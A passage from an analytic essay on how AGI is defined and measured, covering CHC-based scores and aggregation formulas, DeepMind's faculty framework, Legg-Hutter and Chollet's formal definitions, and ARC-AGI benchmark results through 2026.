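GPT-5's ten scores add up to 57, even though one of them is zero. In a sum, strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning depends on working memory, for example, and learning depends on durable long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system scoring 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

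The geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

Fourati treats this and the ordinary average as two cases of one formula. If *s₁* to *s₁₀* are the scores in percent, the generalised mean is

M*ₚ* = ((*s₁ᵖ* + … + *s₁₀ᵖ*)/10)^(1/*p*)

The formula gives the average when *p* is 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati also calculates the result if GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 30 percent and its other scores stayed the same. The table applies his formula to the revised scores and adds a case in which storage rises only to 1 percent.

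| Score for long-term storage | Average (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean (*p* → 0) | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 57 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 57 | 50 | 39 | 9 |
| 30% | 60 | 57 | 54 | 49 |

The geometric mean rises by 39 points when storage goes from nothing to almost nothing, and by only 15 more when storage then rises to 30 percent. That is a serious weakness when the scores come from pass marks, because a small ability may then be scored as zero. In his own calculation, Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. This figure depends almost entirely on the number he chose. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have roughly halved it, since the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2.

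His preferred measure averages M*ₚ* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent, the latter based on an earlier total of 58. The tiny number matters much less here, since replacing it with a true zero and using the revised scores would still give GPT-5 about 22 percent. The range of *p* matters more. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give about 44 percent, and CHC theory provides no reason to prefer either range.

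Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to his measure's 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak evidence because percentages on two different tests need not be on the same scale, and the makers of ARC-AGI-2 could have changed the figure by choosing easier puzzles.

He also argues that people's abilities reinforce one another, because psychology shows that they all correlate. But abilities can correlate without helping one another, as they do in Thomson's model of random elements. If weak memory did hold back reasoning, it would already lower the reasoning score, so a formula that penalises weak memory again would partly count it twice.

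People with amnesia are a useful test of the formula. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form hardly any new long-term memories, but he scored 112 on an IQ test in 1955. A zero for memory storage would have made his geometric mean zero. He needed care for the rest of his life, so Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a high total can hide a disabling weakness. But it seems wrong to conclude that he had no general intelligence.

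The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. If a zero on any subtest made the whole component zero, GPT-5 would score zero on seven of the ten components. Under the same rule, a tone-deaf adult would score zero for hearing. Fourati calculates similar drops and takes them as a sign that the published scores are inflated, but they are at least as good a reason to distrust the rule. He accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

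### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a ten-faculty framework as a rival to the CHC-based score. It draws on experiments, brain imaging, patient studies and computer models as well as test scores. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

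The two lists only partly overlap. Attention, metacognition and social cognition have no component of their own in the CHC-based score, although a few of its tasks involve social understanding. Speed is worth 10 percent of that score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. GPT-5's AGI score might have gone up if OpenAI had run the same model on faster chips.

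The two groups disagree most about memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give working memory, storage and retrieval 30 percent of the total score. They want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities people have, so they do not accept what they call "capability contortions", such as keeping weeks of material in a model's context (the text it can take in at once) to make up for its inability to store memories. Burnell and colleagues think the division between short-term and long-term memory may be specific to human brains. They propose testing how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so. A model that wrote notes to a file and read them back the next day could score well on such tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a capability contortion too.

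Ignoring how a system works can make it unclear what a test measures, a problem Burnell and colleagues discuss. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users get the whole system anyway. But if the system can look up the answers, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching. They would at least give people taking the test the same tools as the machine. The surrounding software can also greatly affect a score. In September 2026, AGI Society listed two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. It scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

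Burnell and colleagues also criticise earlier proposals, including the CHC-based one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They would give the same tasks and instructions to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of these adults whom the system outperforms. They want the tasks to vary in format and difficulty and to be private, so that no system has trained on them. They also want an independent third party to check the tasks and the results.

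A percentile is easier to interpret than a pass mark, but a profile of ten percentiles can still mislead. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people would be above the median on all ten.

The share of people who score above the median on all ten faculties can be calculated if every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, about the usual figure for human ability tests. In the one-factor model, a person's score on each faculty is then proportional to *g* + *sᵢ*, where *g* and the ten specific parts *sᵢ* are independent draws from the same bell curve around zero. All ten scores are above the median only if every *sᵢ* is greater than −*g*. Because the curve is symmetric, −*g* and the ten *sᵢ* are also independent draws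 from it, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest. The share is therefore the chance that −*g* is the smallest, which is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. With uncorrelated faculties, the share would be 1 in 1,024.

Burnell and colleagues overstate their case when they say that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, about ten in eleven adults fail the same test. Their claim is more plausible if lagging means scoring below almost everyone, which would be a real gap in what a system can do.

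Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile that would count as AGI, and the profiles in their paper belong to hypothetical systems. They found few good tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so they launched a public competition to design some, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on June 1, 2026.

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) profiles real systems using adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning, which involves visual puzzles. If these abilities correlate at 0.5 in people, fewer than 1 person in 100,000 would have such a large gap in that direction. Human norms reveal this gap but measure little of the progress at either end, because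 a model can improve greatly on visual puzzles and stay below the 1st percentile, or improve on verbal tests where it already outscores nearly everyone.

### Whether human abilities exist in machines

The main objection to the CHC-based definition is that CHC theory is based on differences among people. Two vocabulary tests belong to the same broad ability because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. The same tests may not correlate in machines, and the list of abilities may omit some that a machine lacks. Factor analysis would hardly detect an ability that all healthy people had to the same degree, which was also the LessWrong entry's objection to *g*.

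GPT-5's scores suggest that some abilities that occur together in people don't always occur together in machines. On working memory, it earned both points for text, neither of the two for sound, one of four for images and one of two for tasks that mix them, so its total of 4 out of 10 is a poor measure of any of these. Its reasoning score may also have depended on vision. According to Khoja and Hiscott, top models did 15 to 40 points better on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as text. Models also did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when the puzzles were enlarged, a change that would hardly trouble a person. Weak vision therefore probably lowered GPT-5's scores for reasoning and working memory as well as for visual processing.

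Ilić and Gignac's failure to fit four CHC abilities to the scores of 591 models also counts against the human divisions, though they may have grouped the benchmarks badly. More direct evidence would come from a test of measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes how to do this, and the method is the one statisticians would use to compare two generations of children. Researchers fit the equation

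score on test *i* = *aᵢ* + *λᵢ* × ability + error

to a sample of people and a sample of models, and compare the *aᵢ* and *λᵢ*. If only the *λᵢ* agree, the test has metric invariance, which means that a given difference in ability produces the same difference in scores in both groups. A statement such as "this model has the working memory of an average adult" needs the *aᵢ* to agree as well. Suppose that *λ* is 10 for both groups but *a* is 50 for people and 70 for models. A person and a model of equal ability will then always score 20 points apart, and anyone who reads the model's score as if it were a person's will overestimate the model by two units of ability.

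The calculation is routine in psychology, but researchers would have trouble meeting its conditions with AI systems:

- They need a large sample of models that developers built independently. Krakauer found only 19 with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, and many of the models on public leaderboards are versions of one another.
- The scores must vary. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for long-term storage, and nobody can estimate a *λ* from test-takers who all have the same score.
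- They need several tests of each ability. Three for each of the ten components would make 30 tests, with an *a* and a *λ* to compare for each.
- They must assume that at least one test works the same way in both groups.

The last condition is the hardest to justify. If models average 20 and 10 points more than people on two tests with *λ* values of 10 and 5, the same scores could mean that models have two more units of ability or that both tests are easier for machines, for instance because of their format. Only a difference that wasn't proportional to *λ*, such as 20 points on both tests, would show that something besides ability differed. Psychologists comparing two generations of children can reasonably assume that some test works the same way for both, but it is less clear which test works the same way for a person reading text and a language model receiving it as numerical codes.

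Researchers have checked invariance more often with personality questionnaires than with ability tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study in which Dorner and colleagues gave such a questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with statements that contradicted each other, and their answers did not fall into the five traits that psychologists find in people. The answers were still consistent by the usual statistic, so consistency did not show that the questionnaire measured the same thing in models as in people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues conclude from tests of 17 models that developers must adapt such tests before using them on machines. Ability tests have correct answers, so agreeing with everything is not a problem, but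 the difficulties with Raven's matrices show that format can still affect scores a great deal.

A jagged profile can occur even when invariance holds. Models could score much lower than people on visual puzzles because they are worse at visual reasoning, while the tests measure visual reasoning equally well in both groups.

The force of the objection depends on how the score is used. The score can still serve as a checklist of things a well-educated adult can do, even if the ten components don't correspond to anything inside a machine, because a system that can't recall yesterday's conversation lacks something useful whatever the reason. In that use, the components affect only which tasks are on the list and how much they count. But Hendrycks and colleagues also use the scores as a diagnosis, writing of deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery" and of parts of an engine that need repair.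 The diagnosis needs evidence that machines have the same parts as human minds.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their starting point by saying that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good reason, perhaps the best available, to compare machines with people, but a weaker reason to divide machines' abilities the way psychologists divide people's. Freiesleben defends human categories on the more practical ground that users will read a model's scores in human terms anyway.

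Neither group claims to have a finished theory. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their list is incomplete, that their examples are specific to English and that other weights could be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and are certain that machines will develop capabilities that don't fit it. Machines can already, for example, generate images directly and perceive their surroundings by laser. These admissions fit the view that a concept and its measure develop together, provided that researchers revise their categories when the results go against them, as Burnell and colleagues say they expect to. Hendrycks and colleagues invite other collections of tasks and weights, but a task list that anyone may change can produce many different scores with the same name.

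### Auditing the definitions

Another weakness, which Aguilera Briones examines, is that somebody has to decide when a definition has been met. His audit of June 2026 covers five families of definitions, which differ in what they count as an achievement. He thinks they measure different quantities, so better data about AI systems would not make them agree. He scores each on five criteria for settling public disputes, and asks who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it.

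One advantage of the psychometric definition is that psychologists developed the theory behind it, CHC, long before AI companies had any interest in the outcome. Aguilera Briones distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the choice of tests, weights and certification, which people made specifically for AI. The theory's standing among psychologists therefore can't show whether 57 percent is the right score for GPT-5.

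These definitions are weaker on certification. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so that testers can use the best tests available at the time and companies can't just train on the answers. Anyone may grade a system and publish an estimate, and readers can decide whether the grading seems reasonable. This would suit research much better than a law or a contract, since two honest graders could disagree about whether a system had reached 100 percent. Burnell and colleagues ask for independent checks, but their framework still has a problem by Aguilera Briones's standards, because DeepMind builds some of the systems the framework would rank.

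People who help write a definition of AGI may not use it in a later dispute. When Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus, according to AGI Society, pointed to a list of ten quite different tasks that he had drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Success on eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus did not use the CHC-based score that he had helped to write a year earlier.

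## Formal definitions: universal intelligence and skill acquisition

CHC theory describes human minds, so a score based on it applies human categories to machines. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence mathematically, in terms that apply equally well to a person, an octopus or a chess program. If they succeeded completely, a tester could decide which of two systems was more intelligent without a theory of how either thinks.

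### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter summarize some seventy definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this summary into a formula.

In each round, an agent sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, somebody tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Rewards take the place of instructions, as food does when people train a dog, so the agent doesn't need to understand language.

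The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 (so the rewards in the coin game would have to shrink over time).
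- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of description halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. An IQ test would count only 10 as correct. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

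Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score on this definition because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions tend to be rewarded does better, since almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. They suggest that some learning algorithms might come close to the human score, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

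Legg and Hutter deliberately leave how an agent works out of their definition. A clever algorithm and an impossibly large table of ready-made answers get the same score if they earn the same rewards. Understanding and consciousness matter only if they affect performance. The score also doesn't depend on the computing resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

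Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest description of an environment would require running all the shorter programs to see what they produce, but some never stop, and there is no general method for identifying which ones. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is. Legg and Hutter don't consider this a flaw, because they distinguish a definition from a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, although they can check a given sequence for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed.

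### What the weights assume

The ranking of agents depends heavily on the weights. Suppose an environment shows an agent two bits and rewards it for predicting the third. If all eight possible three-bit sequences have equal weight, every agent is right in exactly four of them, because after any two bits the third is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. If 000 and 111 have more weight than the other six, an agent that expects repetition scores higher than one that doesn't.

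This is a small instance of the No Free Lunch theorem. Critics have used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible, and Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, but their reply also shows that the ranking depends on an assumption about which environments matter.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The objection seems fair. The razor is advice about what to believe when several hypotheses fit the data, and it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more in evaluating an agent. Legg and Hutter answer that a test should, on average, reward agents for using the razor correctly. That answer assumes the razor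 is good advice for learning from evidence, so universal intelligence includes a theory of how minds ought to reason, though not one of how they work.

The weights also depend on a reference machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs whose lengths determine *K*. Suppose there are two environments, A and B, and two reference machines. One agent collects a total reward of 1 in A and nothing elsewhere, and another does the same in B.

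| | Length of A | Length of B | Score of the agent that succeeds only in A | Score of the agent that succeeds only in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine 1 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Machine 2 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The agents behave identically in both rows, but their ranking reverses.

The choice of machine can greatly change the weight that universal intelligence gives an environment. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a translator program, so description lengths on two machines never differ by more than the length of the translator. For many purposes this difference hardly matters; 100 bits is trivial if a description takes a million. But universal intelligence gives the most weight to environments with very short descriptions, where a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledge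 that a different machine can change how agents rank, yet in the same list of properties they say that their measure depends on no subjective criteria.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how serious the problem is. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. They imagine an environment where rewards depend only on the agent's first action. If the agent starts with the action AIXI would take, it never gets any reward, and otherwise it gets the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine makes this environment so simple that it gets a weight of 0.999. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that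 does nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score with some choice of machine. They conclude that scores of this kind are "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter had earlier suggested allowing only simple machines, and they expected the choice among these to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily universal machines imitate one another. He hoped that a random walk from machine to machine would settle into stable probabilities, which would single out the natural ones, but no such probabilities exist.

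Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from a standard machine, but choosing the standard then raises the same problem. The restriction may not even exclude the rigged machines. One of them favours an environment that permanently withdraws all rewards as soon as the agent departs from a chosen policy. By Leike and Hutter's formula, this machine can make the policy optimal wherever the policy's expected reward is above 0.001 and still need at most 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, so it is also short if both are simple.

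The reply is still of some practical use, because a tester could reasonably trust a ranking of agents that stayed the same under several ordinary programming languages. But people designed those languages to make the tasks they care about easy to describe, so even a stable ranking could reflect human priorities.

No agent would rank above any other if we dropped the weights and called one agent more intelligent than another only when it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments, because for any agent some environment rewards its choices and punishes its rival's.

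### Chollet's definition: efficiency in acquiring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all. He argues that developers can make a program more skilled without making it more intelligent, by building in knowledge or supplying practice data. For example, a program that stores situations with good responses and looks up the nearest match can master any video game if its developers can generate unlimited practice, but it would learn almost nothing it could use elsewhere.

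He instead defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a chosen scope of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how much it had to generalise. In simplified notation, his formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ωθ* × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, *ω* is the value of reaching it, and Pr(*C*) is the probability of a course of training, *C*. The sum covers only courses that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that often fails to learn scores lower. The other quantities are shares of the shortest program that solves the task. *P*, for priors, is the share the system contains before training. *E*, for experience, measures the relevant new information it receives during training. *GD*, generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing given both the initial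 system and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and that systems X and Y both learn to solve it.

| | Known beforehand | Gained from training | Still missing | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 20 bits | 40 bits | 40 bits | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |
| Y | 60 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |

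A test of skill would find no difference between them, but on this task X is well over twice as intelligent by Chollet's formula.

Legg and Hutter's definition would give the giant table of ready-made answers a very high score, while Chollet's would give it zero on any task whose solution it already contained, because it would have nothing left to learn. Both formulas are exact, but they disagree because Legg and Hutter began with the idea of succeeding and Chollet with the idea of learning. Which idea should be called intelligence can't be settled mathematically. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

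Chollet doesn't claim that his formula is the only correct definition, and he lets it depend on human concerns. The values *ω* express a "subjective frame of reference", so a tester evaluating human-like intelligence would assign no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale because he considers human intelligence highly specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, for example, but very bad at finding the longest. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which helps a person do many sports but wouldn't equip anyone for the surface of Venus.

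Chollet's formula also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so it too is uncomputable and depends on the choice of reference machine. If translating programs from one machine to another takes 50 bits, switching machines could greatly change the shares the formula assigns for a 100-bit solution.

### The psychology in the ARC puzzles

Since nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet designed a benchmark based on the same ideas, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker must work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. In one puzzle, a shape slides until it touches a second shape, and in another, the answer is the shape that appears most often. The original version had 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, and 200 of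 the evaluation puzzles were private.

The score is the percentage of puzzles solved and contains no estimate of *P*, *E* or *GD*. Chollet tried to control these through the design: the puzzles are new to the test-taker and its developers, each gives only a few examples, and all assume the same short list of prior knowledge.

Chollet took this list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people are born with. According to the theory, infants expect the world to contain objects that persist and move as wholes, and agents that pursue goals. Infants also have a sense of small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet calls the theory a credible foundation and says that psychologists haven't determined the exact list with much certainty. So a definition written in the language of computer science needs a theory of human minds before it can be used as a test.

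An error in the theory might not matter much. If babies learn that objects persist, rather than being born expecting it, the knowledge moves from *P* to *E* and their sum can stay the same. It would matter more if the list omitted something that people bring to the puzzles and machines lack. Models had trouble with enlarged ARC puzzles, which suggests that human vision may be one such omission.

Chollet says that nobody should use a test that assumes certain priors on AI systems with more extensive ones. Taken literally, this would rule out language models, which are trained on much of the internet before they are tested.

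### ARC-AGI from 2019 to December 2026

In 2019 Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning technique could solve ARC, and that a program that matched human scores on it could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. AI systems can now solve the benchmark, since renamed ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from 2025.

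A model can score high on ARC-AGI-1 without broad abilities. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, small by current standards, that researchers trained from scratch on ARC data alone. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The model solved about 76 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles but scored only about 17 percent on ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that ARC-AGI-2 was a better measure of the same concept, because it was harder to solve by specialising.

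Specialised systems soon caught up there too. The ARC Prize foundation runs an annual contest in which entries must solve hidden puzzles offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85 percent. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

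ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for the contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the switch to games the first major format change since 2019 and lists exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment as the new capabilities it requires.

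The scoring also changed. The score for each completed level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent of the credit. Accounts of the human standard differ. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the second-best of ten first-time players, with no bonus for beating that player. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses the upper median of human players and allows up to 115 percent for a level. If the second-best player needs 10 actions, the upper-median player 14 and the AI 20, the AI scores 25 percent by the first standard and 49 percent by the second.

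Scores rose quickly in any case. The table combines figures from The Decoder, ARC Prize and Faisal.

| 2026 | System | Test set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
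| December | Tufa Labs, contest winner | contest | 72.56% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | "provider adapter" | 100% |

Part of the rise came from the software around the models. The official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a rise from 7.8 to 38.3 percent. That is nearly fivefold rather than threefold, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are acceptable if all users can access them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, but that software containing knowledge of the benchmark is not. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains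 that by September the organisation's standard set-up allowed a model to carry notes forward.

An experiment with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows why Chollet's rule makes sense. With hand-made software, the model scored 97.1 percent on a game the software's makers knew and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one, because the skill came from what the makers had built into the software.

Practice may explain some of the models' progress. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning. But Anthropic developed that model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below an older model, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar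 games, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. If he is right, Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score partly reflects prior knowledge rather than efficient learning. The scoring rule can't correct for this because it counts only actions within the game, not earlier training or the reasoning between moves.

Whether ARC-AGI-3 measures the same concept as its predecessors depends on how broadly one defines it. Chollet's 2019 definition was about efficient learning and already covered games. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 recorded only whether the test-taker found the answer. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the original definition in that it counts how much experience in the game the test-taker needed.

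The narrower concept that the ARC-AGI tests measure has changed. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says that the earlier versions measured "passive fluid intelligence" and that ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation to new interactive environments. A system could be excellent at inferring rules from examples but poor at deciding what to try next. The tests' makers also design every version to be easy for people and hard for AI, so what the series measures depends partly on what current systems can't do.

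Researchers don't agree on what the new scores reflect either. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 to perception, not planning. The Decoder concludes the opposite from Opus 4.6's score of 97.1 percent, reasoning that a model that could not perceive the game would not have done so well. That argument is weak, because the hand-made software may have handled some of the perception. A direct check would be to give the same models each game as pictures, as numbers and as a list of objects, and compare the scores.

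### Definitions meant for any species

Chollet accepts a human frame of reference, but other researchers still hope to avoid one. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to generate further examples of a concept from given examples. The concept could be a style of drawing, correct solutions to calculus problems or behaviour that achieves a goal. Judges, human or automatic, rate the original and generated examples. The system is *ε*-intelligent with respect to that concept if no judge finds a difference between the two sets larger than a tolerance *ε*.

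Suppose one judge gives a set of genuine drawings an average score of 0.90 and a system's imitations 0.86, while a more expert judge gives them 0.90 and 0.70. With a tolerance of 0.05, the system passes if only the less expert judge takes part and fails if both do. Ng says that people choose to study the concepts that serve their needs, and that judges must be more precise than the tolerance. These are sensible rules for a particular test, but they reintroduce human interests. For Ng, a system is more generally intelligent if it succeeds with a wider range of concepts, so anyone comparing two systems still has to decide how to count concepts.

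The definition also seems too easy to satisfy. A photocopier that returns exactly the examples it received passes with a difference of zero, whoever the judges are. Ng might accept this, since he allows systems that rely on memorisation to count as intelligent and treats learning separately. Chollet would call the photocopier a clear case of skill without intelligence.

*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as success over regions of increasing sensory complexity. This gives only a partial order, so it may not be possible to rank two agents that succeed in different regions. The definition avoids some of the arbitrariness of weights, but someone still has to say what makes one sensory input more complex than another. The paper also concludes that an evaluator can reliably judge only systems whose senses and ways of interpreting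 sensory input overlap enough with its own. If that is right, people could write a definition that applied to every species and still be unable to use it reliably on the minds least like theirs.

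## Measuring without a definition of intelligence

All the formal definitions leave someone to choose which environments, tasks or judges should count. Some testers prefer to measure intelligence without defining it first. Their slogan comes from the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is "what the tests test".

### Boring, Bridgman and operational definitions

The slogan sounds more dogmatic than the article it comes from. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring began by observing that people's scores differ a lot, that people can't change their scores much by trying harder, and that a second test ranks them in roughly the same order as the first. He concluded that measurable intelligence must "at the start" mean the capacity to do well on such tests. He admitted this definition was narrow, wished psychologists had picked a more technical word, and expected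 to extend it when research allowed.

He had already begun to extend it by the end of the article. He noted that whole batteries of tests correlate more closely with one another than the separate tests in them do. He explained that each test draws on a common factor and on a special ability, and that the special abilities cancel out in the total score. By then he was using "intelligence" much as Spearman did, to mean something the score estimates rather than the score itself.

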